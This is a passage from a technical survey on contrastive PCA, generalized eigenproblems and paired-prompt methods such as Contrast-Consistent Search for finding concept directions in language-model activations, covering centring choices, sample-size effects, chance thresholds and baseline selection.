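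Choosing the layer on separate data is safer. In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates correct programs from faulty ones. They fitted a direction at every layer on some programming tasks, picked the layer on others, and reported accuracy on a third group. Picking the layer on the test tasks would have given only an upper bound on accuracy.

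The usual method for making steering vectors uses only the activation at the last token of each prompt, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). That activation can carry information from all the preceding text, but it also depends on which token comes last. Ribeiro and colleagues tried both this method and averaging over tokens among 576 configurations, and neither was better in general. With the difference of means and a neutral prompt, they could use OpenCoder-8B's activations to pick the correct program out of four on the BigCodeBench benchmark 74.8% of the time when averaging over the response, against 48.6% with the last token. The last token did better for Mistral-7B on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, with 64.6% against 49.8% for averaging.

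Collecting activations one token later can change the order of the principal components. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) applied plain PCA to the differences between Llama-2-7B's activations on paired statements with opposite truth values. For statements about cities, the first component classified truth with 99% accuracy at the answer word but only 51% at the full stop that followed. The second component reached 97% at the full stop, so truth was still represented there, but something else varied more.

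### Text length and very large coordinates

Averaging makes the covariance depend on text length. Suppose that along some direction $B$ is the variance between texts and $W$ is the variance between tokens of one text. If the tokens' deviations are independent, the average over $T$ tokens has variance

$$B+\frac{W}{T}.$$

Along a direction with $B=0$, prompts of 20 tokens have five times the variance of prompts of 100 tokens. The difference in length alone therefore produces the same ratio as the task signal in the three-direction example. Truncating both sets of prompts to the same number of tokens prevents this.

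An analyst who keeps every token has a different problem, because a text of 1,000 tokens then counts ten times as much as one of 100. Averaging within each text before averaging over the $N$ texts gives them equal weight:

$$S=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}(h_{it}-m)(h_{it}-m)^\top .$$

Xenos and colleagues average the activations of each prompt into a single vector, which reduces the variation between tokens to $W/T$.

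Prompt length matters even more when there are massive activations. If a coordinate equals $a$ at a fraction $f$ of tokens and is near zero elsewhere, its variance is $f(1-f)a^2$. For example, a coordinate that reaches 1,000 at the first token only has a variance of 19,600 in task prompts of 50 tokens and 9,900 in baseline prompts of 100 tokens. The ratio is only 1.98, but the difference is 9,700, so contrastive PCA with $\alpha=1$ would probably rank this coordinate first.

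Leaving out the first token solves this in some models but not in others, such as Qwen-2.5-7B. In those, the analyst can drop every token whose activation is longer than a threshold, using the same threshold for both sets. Scaling all activations to length 1 is not enough, because a token dominated by one coordinate still has a value near 1 there, while an ordinary coordinate in a 4,096-dimensional unit vector has a variance of about 1/4,096. With one such token in 100, the dominant coordinate would have about 40 times the ordinary variance.

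### What each choice of centring keeps

Unlike covariance, scatter includes the shift between the sets' means, and how much the shift adds depends on the reference point. The table shows a direction along which both sets have variance 1. The baseline's mean is 10, and the task's mean is 12 except in the last row.

| Centre | Task spread | Baseline spread | Difference at $\alpha=1$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
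| Each set's own mean | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Midpoint of the two means | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Baseline mean | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Zero (no centring) | 145 | 101 | 44 | 1.44 |
| Zero, task mean 8 | 65 | 101 | −36 | 0.64 |

The first two choices miss the shift, while centring both sets on the baseline's mean counts all of it as task variation.

Without centring, the score depends on where zero is, so a shift away from zero raises it and an equal shift towards zero lowers it. Directions with a large mean common to both sets also dominate plain PCA, even though nothing varies along them. An uncentred matrix still suits ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model's weights, because a weight matrix multiplies the whole activation, including its mean. Feucht points out that ROME uses an uncentred matrix computed from 100,000 samples.

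The mean of all the pooled activations is a common default for the centre, but it moves towards the larger set. In the example, with nine times as many baseline activations as task activations, the mean is 10.2 and the ratio is 4.08. With equal numbers, the mean is at the midpoint and the ratio is 1. The size of the baseline shouldn't determine whether a shift shows up in the ratio, so it is better to choose the centre deliberately.

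Two of the methods that Xenos and colleagues compared with their own show the effect of centring. One subtracts the other class's mean from the target's activations and takes the leading direction, while the other runs PCA around the target's own mean. Xenos and colleagues used each vector to score the words in the vocabulary. For surprise in Gemma-2-9B, the vector centred on the other class had the same top three words as the difference of means ("wow", "trembling" and "prelude"), while PCA around the class's own mean gave "disappeared", "murdered" and "washable". This is a single example, but it agrees with the algebra for cases where the shift between classes is larger than the variation within the target class.

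### How PCA on differences can lose the concept

The steering library repeng shows that centring can remove the concept without warning. Its author's introduction, *representation engineering*, describes subtracting each negative example's activation from that of its positive partner, then taking the first principal component of the differences.

A user might keep the positive prompt fixed, for example "Tell me about oceans.", and vary only the negative one over a list of baseline words. If $h^+$ is the constant positive activation and $h_i^-$ are the negatives, the differences and their mean are

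$$d_i=h^+-h_i^-,\qquad \bar d=h^+-\bar h^- .$$

The mean $\bar d$ is the difference of means, which is the concept vector the user wants. But standard PCA software subtracts the mean first, which leaves

$$d_i-\bar d=-(h_i^--\bar h^-).$$

The positive prompt has dropped out of the calculation, so PCA returns the direction along which the baseline words vary most. A 2026 blog post, *Two bugs in repeng*, confirmed that at every layer the returned vector had an absolute cosine of 1.000 with the first component of the negatives alone. PCA vectors from two halves of the data had a similarity of only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the difference of means.

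The post's claim applies only to constant positive prompts. When both prompts vary, PCA still subtracts the mean difference, but it can find the concept if the concept's strength varies enough from pair to pair. Ribeiro and colleagues also centred the differences before PCA, and the difference of means did better than PCA on both of their benchmarks. Subtracting the mean may be part of the reason, though PCA would also do worse if the pairs varied mostly in length or style.

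EasySteer, a steering framework by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), offers two variants of PCA that differ on exactly this point. "Diff PCA" works on the differences $d_i$, so with ordinary centring it has the same weakness as repeng. "Center PCA" subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its members, which gives the points $+d_i/2$ and $-d_i/2$. Their overall mean is already zero, so PCA has nothing to subtract. Its matrix is

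$$\frac14\big(C_d+\bar d\,\bar d^{\,\top}\big),$$

where $C_d$ is the covariance of the differences. The concept now counts, but it still has to compete. Suppose the positive prompt is constant and the negatives' largest variance is 4, in a direction perpendicular to $\bar d$. If $\bar d$ has length 3, the concept wins by 9 to 4. If it has length 1.5, the concept loses by 2.25 to 4, and Center PCA also returns baseline variation.

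EasySteer chooses the sign of the component by checking whether positive or negative examples have the higher average projection. This check produces a sign even when the direction is unrelated to the concept, so it does not reveal the failure.

*Two bugs in repeng* also reports that the repeng library used a randomised PCA solver without a fixed seed for activations with more than 500 dimensions, so the same data gave a different vector on each run. For weak or abstract concepts, the cosine similarity between vectors from different runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. An exact solver removes this source of variation.

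### Fewer examples than dimensions

When there are fewer baseline activations than dimensions, $C_{\text{base}}$ is singular (it has no inverse). The ratio of task variance to baseline variance then has no upper bound if the task activations vary in a direction in which the baseline activations don't.

Schouten and Bloem remove empty directions from their data with a singular value decomposition. They say this assumes that the positive and negative examples have the same empty directions. That is doubtful for a task set and a baseline made of unrelated texts, since one set may vary in directions where the other doesn't.

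With more examples than dimensions, the baseline covariance matrix is invertible but can still be inaccurate. If the examples are independent and the true variance is 1 in every direction, the smallest measured variance tends to $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ as the number of dimensions $d$ and the number of examples $n$ grow in proportion. With two examples per dimension this is 0.086, so the method can choose a direction whose measured baseline variance is more than ten times too small.

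The difference of means needs much less data. In 4,096 dimensions, a mean has 4,096 entries, while a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. Braun computed steering vectors from subsets of activation pairs and measured their cosine similarity to a vector computed from 500 pairs. On most datasets, the average similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

More pairs can still help. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering improved with more contrastive examples even though the difference vector became shorter. Sampling error explains the shortening. With $n$ independent pairs, the estimated difference $\hat d$ has an expected squared length of

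$$\mathbb E\,\lVert\hat d\rVert^2=\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(C_d)}{n},$$

where $\operatorname{tr}(C_d)$ is the total variance of the differences. The second term is noise, so a long vector from a few pairs is not a sign of a strong concept.

### How large a ratio arises by chance

Generalized eigendecomposition searches all directions for the largest ratio, so it also finds the largest sampling error. Random matrix theory gives the size of this effect. Let the two sets be independent samples from one distribution in $p$ dimensions, with $n_1$ task examples and $n_2$ baseline examples. Write $y_1=p/n_1$ and $y_2=p/n_2$, both below 1. As all three numbers grow in proportion, the largest ratio tends to

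$$\rho_{\max}=\left(\frac{1+q}{1-y_2}\right)^2,\qquad q^2=y_1+y_2-y_1y_2,$$

and the smallest tends to the same expression with $1-q$ in place of $1+q$. Wang and Yao (2015), in *Extreme eigenvalues of large-dimensional spiked Fisher matrices with application*, give this range and do not require Gaussian data. With 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 examples in each set, $q=0.6$ and the largest ratio is $(1.6/0.8)^2=4$, although the true ratio is 1 in every direction.

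They also prove that when only a few directions differ, a true ratio up to $(1+q)/(1-y_2)$ gives a measured ratio that tends to $\rho_{\max}$, so it looks the same as chance. A larger true ratio can be distinguished from chance, but its measured value is too high.

| Examples per dimension, in each set | Chance range of the ratio | True ratio needed to stand out | Measured value of a true ratio of 5 |
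|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07–13.9 | above 3.73 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 0.25–4.0 | above 2.00 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 0.39–2.5 | above 1.60 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 0.52–1.9 | above 1.38 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 0.75–1.3 | above 1.15 | 5.1 |

For a model with 4,096 dimensions, ten examples per dimension means about 41,000 independent examples in each set. Extra baseline text helps more than extra task text and is usually easier to get. The chance maximum is 2.2 with 5 task examples and 100 baseline examples per dimension, and 3.3 with those numbers reversed.

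*The Tracy-Widom law for the Largest Eigenvalue of F Type Matrix* (Han, Pan and Zhang, 2015) describes how the largest ratio fluctuates around its limit, and uses this to test whether two covariances are equal. For 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 examples per set, the formula gives a 5% cutoff of about 4.03, so the fluctuation is tiny compared with the gap between the true ratio of 1 and the limit of 4. The result also covers the finite ratios when the baseline has directions with no variance, as long as the two sets together have more examples than dimensions.

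These formulas assume independent examples, but tokens from the same text are not independent. For example, 500 texts of 200 tokens each give 100,000 activations. In 1,000 dimensions, the largest ratio expected by chance would be 1.3 if the tokens were independent. If all tokens in a text had identical activations, there would be only 500 distinct examples, and the ratio would have no upper bound. Real texts lie in between, and the effective sample size differs by direction. Activations along a direction that tracks the topic change little within a text, so the effective sample size is close to the number of texts. For a direction that tracks the current token, it is closer to the number of tokens. Slowly changing properties such as topic are therefore the most likely to produce a high ratio by chance.

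Adding a ridge to the baseline also changes the maximum expected by chance, and massive activations fit poorly with the theorems' assumption that extreme values are rare. Measuring this maximum on the actual data is therefore safer than relying on the formula.

### Checking a result

The following procedure works for both subtraction and division. It treats each text as a single unit throughout, because putting tokens from the same text on both sides of a split would make the results look more reliable than they are.

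1. Set some texts from both sets aside. Choose the layer, the contrast weight or ridge, and the number of directions without using them.
2. Shuffle the task and baseline labels among the remaining texts, refit, and record the largest eigenvalue. Repeat this about 200 times, including any choice of layer that used the labels. If the method centres each set on its own mean, do so before shuffling. For paired prompts, swap the labels within pairs at random instead.
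3. Compare the real eigenvalue with the shuffled ones. If it is not clearly above them, the data give no evidence of a difference.
4. Measure the ratio or difference along the fitted directions on the held-out texts. In the case with 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 examples per set, a direction found by chance has a ratio of about 4 on the data used to fit it. On another 5,000 Gaussian examples per set, its ratio would be about $1.00\pm0.03$.
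5. Fit the method separately on two halves of the texts and compare the subspaces by their principal angles. To do this, compute perpendicular unit bases $W_1$ and $W_2$. The singular values of $W_1^\top W_2$ are the cosines of the angles. For two random subspaces of $k$ dimensions in a space of $d$, the average squared cosine is $k/d$, or 0.002 for 10 dimensions out of 4,096.
6. Put the same number of plain PCA directions and random directions through whatever test comes next, such as classification or steering.

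Passing the shuffle test shows only that the two sets differ, and a difference in prompt length is enough to pass it. Comparing the halves can also mislead, because the vector dominated by a massive activation would be almost identical in both, even if it had little or nothing to do with the task.

Activations can have very little variance in most directions, so a random direction drawn uniformly may carry almost no variance and be too easy for the fitted directions to outperform. Drawing some of the random directions to match the variance of the fitted ones makes the comparison fairer.

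## What can be found from pairs of prompts that differ in one respect?

A separate reference set can differ from the task in topic, length or style, and comparing the two sets will pick up these differences too. Pairs of prompts avoid much of this problem because a researcher writes the same text twice and changes one thing, as in "Grass is green." and "Grass is not green." The content the two texts share then serves as the baseline for the change.

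### Sums and differences

Let $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ be the activations for the affirmation and the denial in pair $i$, after subtracting the mean of all affirmations from the first and the mean of all denials from the second. In the ideal case,

$$x_i^+=c_i+a_i t,\qquad x_i^-=c_i-a_i t,$$

where $c_i$ is the content the two texts share and $t$ is the direction of the changed feature. If that feature is truth, $a_i$ is positive when the affirmation is true and negative when it is false. The sum of the two activations is $2c_i$ and the difference is $2a_it$, so adding cancels the changed feature and subtracting cancels everything else.

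Real pairs only approximate this. Along any direction $v$,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(v^\top(x^+\pm x^-)\big)=\mathrm{Var}(v^\top x^+)+\mathrm{Var}(v^\top x^-)\pm 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(v^\top x^+,v^\top x^-).$$

Content shared by the two prompts in a pair makes their activations covary positively, which raises the variance of their sum and lowers the variance of their difference. A feature that flips within each pair makes them covary negatively and has the opposite effect.

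### Contrast-Consistent Search and PCA on the differences

Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search in 2022 to find out, without labels, whether a model represents a statement as true. They answered each yes–no question both ways and trained a linear probe $p(x)=\sigma(\theta^\top x+b)$ to minimise

$$\big[p(x^+)+p(x^-)-1\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. The second, the confidence loss, rules out the trivial solution in which every probability is 0.5. The probe trained with these losses averaged 71.2% accuracy over five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on labels. Burns and colleagues also applied plain PCA to the same pairs, using the first component of the differences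 $x^+-x^-$ as the probe, and its accuracy was 70.1%. Neither method determines the sign, so they used whichever sign gave the higher accuracy. PCA on pair differences is still common, and Ribeiro and colleagues list it with the difference of means as the two prominent ways to turn pairs into a direction.

Burns and colleagues centred the "Yes" and "No" prompts separately because each pair differs in these words as well as in truth. Centring removes the effect of the words, but it also removes the truth signal unless "Yes" is right in some pairs and wrong in others. If "Yes" is right in a share $p$ of the pairs and the truth signal always has the same strength, centring leaves a fraction $4p(1-p)$ of its mean square, which is all of it at $p=50\%$, 4% at 99% and none at 100%. A constant positive prompt causes a similar loss in the steering library repeng.

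Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested unbalanced training data on solutions to school mathematics problems. Contrast-Consistent Search and PCA on the differences did much worse when the training set contained only correct solutions than when it was balanced, as the formula predicts. They did as well or better when it contained only incorrect solutions, which surprised the researchers. This may be because some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others. Centring removes only the average of $a_i$, so this variation in signal strength remains along $t$.

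### Why the search needs its second loss

Schouten and Bloem removed one loss at a time from Contrast-Consistent Search, using activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B on five datasets where the method works well. Average accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% without the consistency loss, but fell to between 60% and 70% without the confidence loss.

The confidence loss seems to do more than rule out the empty solution. Schouten and Bloem tried other safeguards in its place, fixing the probe's length at 1 and removing directions in which the data do not vary, but accuracy was still only 58% to 74%.

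Probes trained only for consistency were nearly orthogonal to the leading principal components of the activations. On film reviews, probes trained only for confidence had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first component. The confidence loss therefore pulls the probe towards directions of high variance.

This pull towards high variance is useful because any direction along which activations hardly vary is trivially consistent. All the probabilities are close to 0.5, so those of a statement and its negation add up to about one regardless of what the direction represents. But the pull also favours high-variance directions when the feature of interest varies little. Schouten and Bloem concluded that the sum of the two readings should be small relative to the readings themselves, a property they call relative contrast consistency.

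### The difference form and the ratio form

This property leads to an eigenvalue problem, which has an exact solution and needs no random starting point. Let the rows of $X_+$ and $X_-$ be the centred activations, let $C=X_++X_-$ and $D=X_+-X_-$, and let $X$ contain the rows of both matrices. The difference form compares variances by subtraction:

$$(C^\top C-X^\top X)\,n=\lambda n,\qquad (D^\top D-X^\top X)\,t=\mu t .$$

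The best direction has the lowest $\lambda$, where adding the pair shrinks the variance most, or the highest $\mu$, where subtracting increases it most. These turn out to be the same direction. Since $X^\top X=X_+^\top X_++X_-^\top X_-$, the squared terms cancel and leave

$$C^\top C-X^\top X=K,\qquad D^\top D-X^\top X=-K,\qquad K=X_+^\top X_-+X_-^\top X_+ .$$

A matrix and its negative have the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of opposite sign, so the sum and the difference give the same directions in reverse order.

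The ratio form divides by the variance of the pooled activations, so its solutions are generalized eigenvectors:

$$C^\top C\,n=\lambda X^\top X\,n,\qquad D^\top D\,t=\mu X^\top X\,t .$$

Substituting $X^\top X\pm K$ on the left gives $Kn=(\lambda-1)X^\top Xn$ and $-Kt=(\mu-1)X^\top Xt$. The two problems again have the same eigenvectors, with $\mu=2-\lambda$. The two readings in every pair are exact opposites when $\mu=2$, uncorrelated when $\mu=1$ and identical when $\mu=0$.

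Both forms are versions of methods from earlier sections. Since $D^\top D-C^\top C=-2K$, the difference form is contrastive PCA with the differences as the task, the sums as the baseline and $\alpha=1$. The ratio form ranks directions by the variance of the differences divided by the variance of the sums, because this ratio equals $\mu/(2-\mu)$, which increases with $\mu$.

A made-up example shows how the rankings can differ:

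| Direction | Variance of each member | Correlation within pairs | Variance of sum | Variance of difference | Difference form ($\mu$) | Ratio form ($\mu$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 20 | 0.7 | 68 | 12 | −28 | 0.30 |
| Truth | 2.5 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 | 1.90 |
| Faint direction | 0.01 | −0.95 | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.019 | 1.95 |

PCA on the differences ranks wording first. Most of the variation in wording cancels within each pair, but wording varies so much that what remains is still larger than the truth signal. The difference form ranks truth first. The ratio form ranks the faint direction first, as ratios do without a ridge term. Like generalized contrastive PCA, it reaches its maximum score in many directions when there are too few pairs.

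Schouten and Bloem hoped to find two vectors, one that separates true from false and one along which activations move when truth changes. Their equations return a single vector for both, which they regard as a failure. The ratio form can give both vectors if $a_i$ and $c_i$ are uncorrelated in the ideal pairs above. Its leading vector is then a filter, which separates true from false, and multiplying this vector by the pooled covariance gives the pattern $t$, along which activations move.

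### Results on nine datasets

Schouten and Bloem compared the methods at two tokens, the answer word and the full stop after it. They ran Contrast-Consistent Search from 30 random starts. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent at the answer word, then at the full stop:

| Dataset | Contrast-Consistent Search, worst run | Median run | Best run | PCA on differences | Difference form | Ratio form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
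| Comparisons | 100 / 92 | 100 / 92 | 100 / 92 | 100 / 56 | 100 / 93 | 100 / 94 |
| Spanish–English translation | 99 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 98 / 99 | 98 / 99 | 98 / 99 |
| Cities and countries | 99 / 98 | 99 / 98 | 99 / 99 | 99 / 51 | 99 / 99 | 99 / 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 / 92 | 94 / 93 | 94 / 93 | 94 / 53 | 94 / 93 | 94 / 93 |
| IMDB film reviews | 86 / 87 | 87 / 88 | 88 / 89 | 87 / 87 | 87 / 89 | 87 / 88 |
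| EntailmentBank | 84 / 48 | 86 / 93 | 87 / 94 | 82 / 86 | 84 / 89 | 86 / 90 |
| SNLI (inference) | 49 / 81 | 86 / 85 | 90 / 93 | 77 / 81 | 82 / 87 | 73 / 87 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 51 / 47 | 55 / 47 | 68 / 52 | 54 / 49 | 53 / 48 | 52 / 47 |
| RTE (inference) | 46 / 45 | 50 / 57 | 61 / 68 | 49 / 58 | 50 / 58 | 50 / 56 |

The eigenproblems match Contrast-Consistent Search to within about two percentage points when all of its runs agree. When the runs disagree, the eigenproblems give a single result within their range, which is not always better than that of a typical run. On EntailmentBank at the full stop, the runs ranged from 48% to 94% with a median of 93%, while the eigenproblems reached 89% and 90%. Burns and colleagues reduced the risk of a bad run by doing ten runs and keeping the one with the lowest loss, which requires no labels.

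At the answer word, PCA on the differences scored within two points of the difference form on eight datasets. At the full stop, it scored 51% to 56% on comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews, where the eigenproblems scored 93% to 99%. Truth was still among the later components, as in the earlier results on cities. The second component reached 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth reached 94% on comparisons.

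This may be because PCA on the differences maximises the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, so a direction with a very large variance can come first even if it does not flip within pairs. The difference form subtracts the two variances and keeps only the covariance. Schouten and Bloem also think PCA probably found a direction with high overall variance at the full stop.

At the answer word, the changed feature is often the largest difference within a pair, since the two texts have different words at that position. This makes the direction easier for PCA to find, but the direction may partly reflect the words instead of their truth. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, measured this effect with true and false sentences that differed in one content word. When both sentences ended with a full stop, activations at that token could not separate them at the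 embedding layer, before the model had computed anything. When Vicidomini left out the full stop and read the content word, the average AUROC at the embedding layer was 0.534 over six models. In later layers, the advantage of a full probe over a single direction fell from 0.094 to 0.016. Vicidomini concludes that reading at the answer word can make truth look more one-dimensional than it is.

### When the pairs differ in something else

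No method does well on COPA, a set of questions about cause and effect. Schouten and Bloem looked at the pairs with the most extreme readings on the difference form's top eigenvector and found that it tracked sentiment. One prompt states that a host served dinner to his guests and asks which effect is more likely, that the guests were gracious or that they went hungry. The answer that they went hungry had a reading of 3.2, and the answer that they were gracious had a reading of −2.3. Other unpleasant answers, such as a man stalking a woman, also had high readings.

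The second eigenvector predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of the 30 runs of Contrast-Consistent Search. The model's activations therefore contain some information about the right answer, but the two answers in a pair often differ even more in sentiment. PCA on the differences was enough to find this, since its second component reached 71%. Identifying the second direction as the useful one required labels.

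The eigenvalues can indicate, without labels, whether more than one feature flips consistently within the pairs. On Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue of the difference form is much larger than the rest, so one feature flips consistently. On COPA, two eigenvalues stand out, and on SNLI the values decline gradually. The first eigenvalue dominated least on the datasets where Contrast-Consistent Search depended most on its random start, which suggests that different runs find different features.

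This spread can be measured by dividing each eigenvalue by their total and computing $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$ from the resulting shares $p_i$. The result is 1 if one direction has all the variance and 10 if ten directions have equal shares. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) applies this measure to conceptors, matrices that act as soft projections onto high-variance directions. Pair differences were more spread out than activations from the target texts alone in all 21 combinations of model and target. Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's therefore doesn't by itself concentrate the variation in a few directions. A wide spread is most informative when a comparable set of pairs has a narrow spread.

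A single dominant eigenvalue would show that the pairs isolate one feature, but not that it is the intended one. Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B one correct and one incorrect solution to each mathematics problem, and introduced an explicit unwanted feature by adding a remark that a character agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods, including some that used labels from an easier task. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is more salient to the model.

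Another experiment used political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. The prompts asked whether each statement was factually correct, and the two prompts in each pair differed only in the answer. Contrast-Consistent Search and PCA on the differences still agreed more with the labels for political leaning than with those for accuracy. So two prompts can differ in a single word while their activations differ mainly in a feature that the question did not mention.

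### Truth and polarity

To find several features at once, Schouten and Bloem wrote four statements about each city, saying that it is or is not in the correct country and that it is or is not in an incorrect one. Only the affirmation of the correct country and the negation of the incorrect one are true. They applied the difference form to the sum of all four activations, which is equivalent to using the differences between all six pairs.

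On held-out cities, the first eigenvector separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements that name the correct country from those that name an incorrect one, whether or not they contain "not". The third separated affirmations from negations. Four points span at most three dimensions once their average is subtracted, so the design explains why there are three directions. The experiment shows that the directions are the same from city to city and that each matches one of the three features.

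The top direction in the differences between true and false statements doesn't always represent truth. Vicidomini decomposed these differences in Qwen2.5-1.5B without centring them. With affirmations and negations mixed, the top direction had a cosine of 0.959 with what Vicidomini calls the polarity direction, and only 0.157 with the general truth direction. Because the differences aren't centred, swapping the labels within a pair only changes the sign of one row of the difference matrix $D$. This leaves $D^\top D$ unchanged, so the method needs labels only to choose an overall sign.

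Vicidomini computes the polarity direction as $t_A-t_N$, where $t_A$ is the average true-minus-false difference for affirmations and $t_N$ is the same for negations. Writing out the four averages shows that this vector separates statements with the correct content word from those with the wrong one, so it corresponds to Schouten and Bloem's second eigenvector, not their third. In the Qwen model, $t_A$ and $t_N$ had a cosine of −0.415, so if they are similar in length, $t_A-t_N$ is longer than the general truth direction $t_A+t_N$ and ranks ahead of it. A direction fitted only to affirmations had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmations but 0.079 on negations, where it almost completely reversed the ranking of true and false statements.

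Negation also adds a word, which could itself cause a difference. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, checked for this by replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" in pairs of harmful and safe statements. The scores of Contrast-Consistent Search got worse in models that had consistently separated the two kinds of statement, as expected if the probe had relied on the meaning of "not", but not in the other models.

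Treating "is true" and "is false" as opposite directions is also only an approximation. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the two directions had an effective rank of 1.73 or 1.93, depending on the probe, where 1 would mean they lay on a single line. However, these probes were trained to distinguish more than two classes, which can by itself keep the two directions from being exactly opposite.

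### Pairs that share the signal

Pairs can also serve the reverse purpose. Wu, Sun and Yang (2025), in *PCA++*, assume that the two members of a pair share the signal and differ in their background, as when the same handwritten digit appears on two different patches of grass. Their simpler method, PCA+, takes the top eigenvectors of

$$S^+=\frac{1}{2n}\big(X_+^\top X_-+X_-^\top X_+\big).$$

This matrix is Schouten and Bloem's $K$ divided by $2n$. PCA+ uses its largest eigenvalues, which correspond to what the two prompts in a pair share, while the difference form uses the most negative ones, which correspond to what flips between the two prompts.

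Background that is independent within pairs has an expected value of zero in $S^+$, but sampling error can still be large. With 500 pairs and a background variance of 500, the standard error is about $500/\sqrt{500}\approx 22$, enough to hide a signal with a variance of 10 to 20. PCA++ therefore maximises $\operatorname{tr}(V^\top S^+V)$ under the added constraint $V^\top SV=I$, where $S$ is the covariance of one member of the pairs. The constraint gives the projected data an identity covariance matrix, so high variance alone does not favour a direction. The solution comes from the generalized eigenvalue problem $S^+v=\lambda Sv$.

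Wu and colleagues simulated 500 pairs in 200 dimensions, with five signal directions and five much stronger background directions. They measured error by the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces, which ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1. Plain PCA and PCA+ had an error of 0.999, and PCA++ had 0.225. With a weaker background, the error of PCA+ fell to 0.713, and to 0.222 with 5,000 pairs in 2,000 dimensions, about the same as PCA++. On 5,000 pairs of images of digits on grass, PCA++ clearly separated zeros from ones, while plain PCA did not. Contrastive PCA had needed a separate set of grass images to separate them.

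With many dimensions, PCA++ becomes unstable unless it keeps only the top $s$ principal components of $S$. The theorem of Wu and colleagues requires $s$ to be at least the number of signal directions, but that minimum can't be enough when the background is stronger than the signal, because the background directions then come first among the components. In their simulations, Wu and colleagues set $s$ to at least the total number of signal and background directions.

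They also report that contrastive PCA is erratic on such pairs, with half the sum as the task, half the difference as the baseline and $\alpha=1$. But subtracting the baseline's covariance from the task's gives exactly $S^+$, so the method they tested is PCA+.

Wu and colleagues did not try PCA++ on language models. It would suit pairs of texts that have the same tone but different topics, if the goal is to find the tone. For a statement and its negation, it would return their shared topic.

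### How much of the work do the pairs do?

The original results may mean that Contrast-Consistent Search gets most of its accuracy from the pairs and little from its special losses, since PCA on the same differences had 98% of its accuracy. The variance formula also shows that PCA contains a version of both losses, because the variance it maximizes is larger when readings are confident (large variances) and when the two readings in a pair are opposite (negative covariance).

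Results on the nine datasets support this reading at the answer word, where accuracy averaged 82% for PCA on the differences, 83% for the difference form and 84% for the median run of Contrast-Consistent Search. At the full stop, the averages were 69%, 84% and 84%. Burns and colleagues' prompts generally ended with the answer, so their comparison mostly covers the case that favours PCA.

Pairing the prompts still helped considerably at the full stop, because truth was among the first four components on all three datasets where PCA failed to put it first. Without labels, however, PCA gives no reason to choose the second or fourth component over the first. Comparing the differences with the pooled activations put truth first on all three datasets.

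## How does the choice of baseline change the directions found?

When prompts come in pairs, each prompt serves as the baseline for the other. In most other work the researcher has to choose a baseline, and that choice determines which directions the method can find. A direction scores high only if the task's activations vary much more along it than the baseline's do. A good baseline therefore contains the variation the researcher wants to remove but not the variation they want to find. Collecting more data does not fix a baseline that fails to meet either requirement.

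### One task, three baselines

In the three-direction example, the task variances are 100 for formatting, 10 for the task signal and 0.05 for the nearly silent direction. The table keeps these fixed and changes only the baseline, with the contrast weight $\alpha$ at 1:

| Baseline | Baseline variances | Scores at $\alpha=1$ | Top component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 98, 2, 0.001 | 2, 8, 0.049 | Task signal |
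| Contaminated | 98, 9.5, 0.001 | 2, 0.5, 0.049 | Formatting |
| Unrelated | 20, 2, 0.001 | 80, 8, 0.049 | Formatting |

The contaminated baseline already contains the task, as general mathematics text would if the task were arithmetic. Subtracting it cancels nearly all of the task signal, and formatting ranks first with a score of only 2. The unrelated baseline comes from a domain with a much more uniform layout, such as novels, so subtracting it leaves 80 of the 100 units of formatting.

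Changing the contrast weight $\alpha$ barely helps. With the contaminated baseline, the task signal ranks first only when $\alpha$ is between about 1.02 and 1.05. With the unrelated baseline, it never ranks first, because the nearly silent direction overtakes it at $\alpha\approx4.98$, just before the task signal would overtake formatting at $\alpha=5$.

Dividing the variances does no better. With the unrelated baseline, formatting and the task signal both have a ratio of 5, and adding any ridge term ranks formatting above the task signal. With the contaminated baseline, the ratios are 1.02 and 1.05, and the difference between them is smaller than the sampling error from 1,000 examples per set.

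How much contamination is too much depends on the means. If a share $p$ of the baseline texts are task texts, and the task's mean lies $\Delta$ units from that of the other texts along the signal, the baseline variance there is

$$2(1-p)+10p+p(1-p)\Delta^2 .$$

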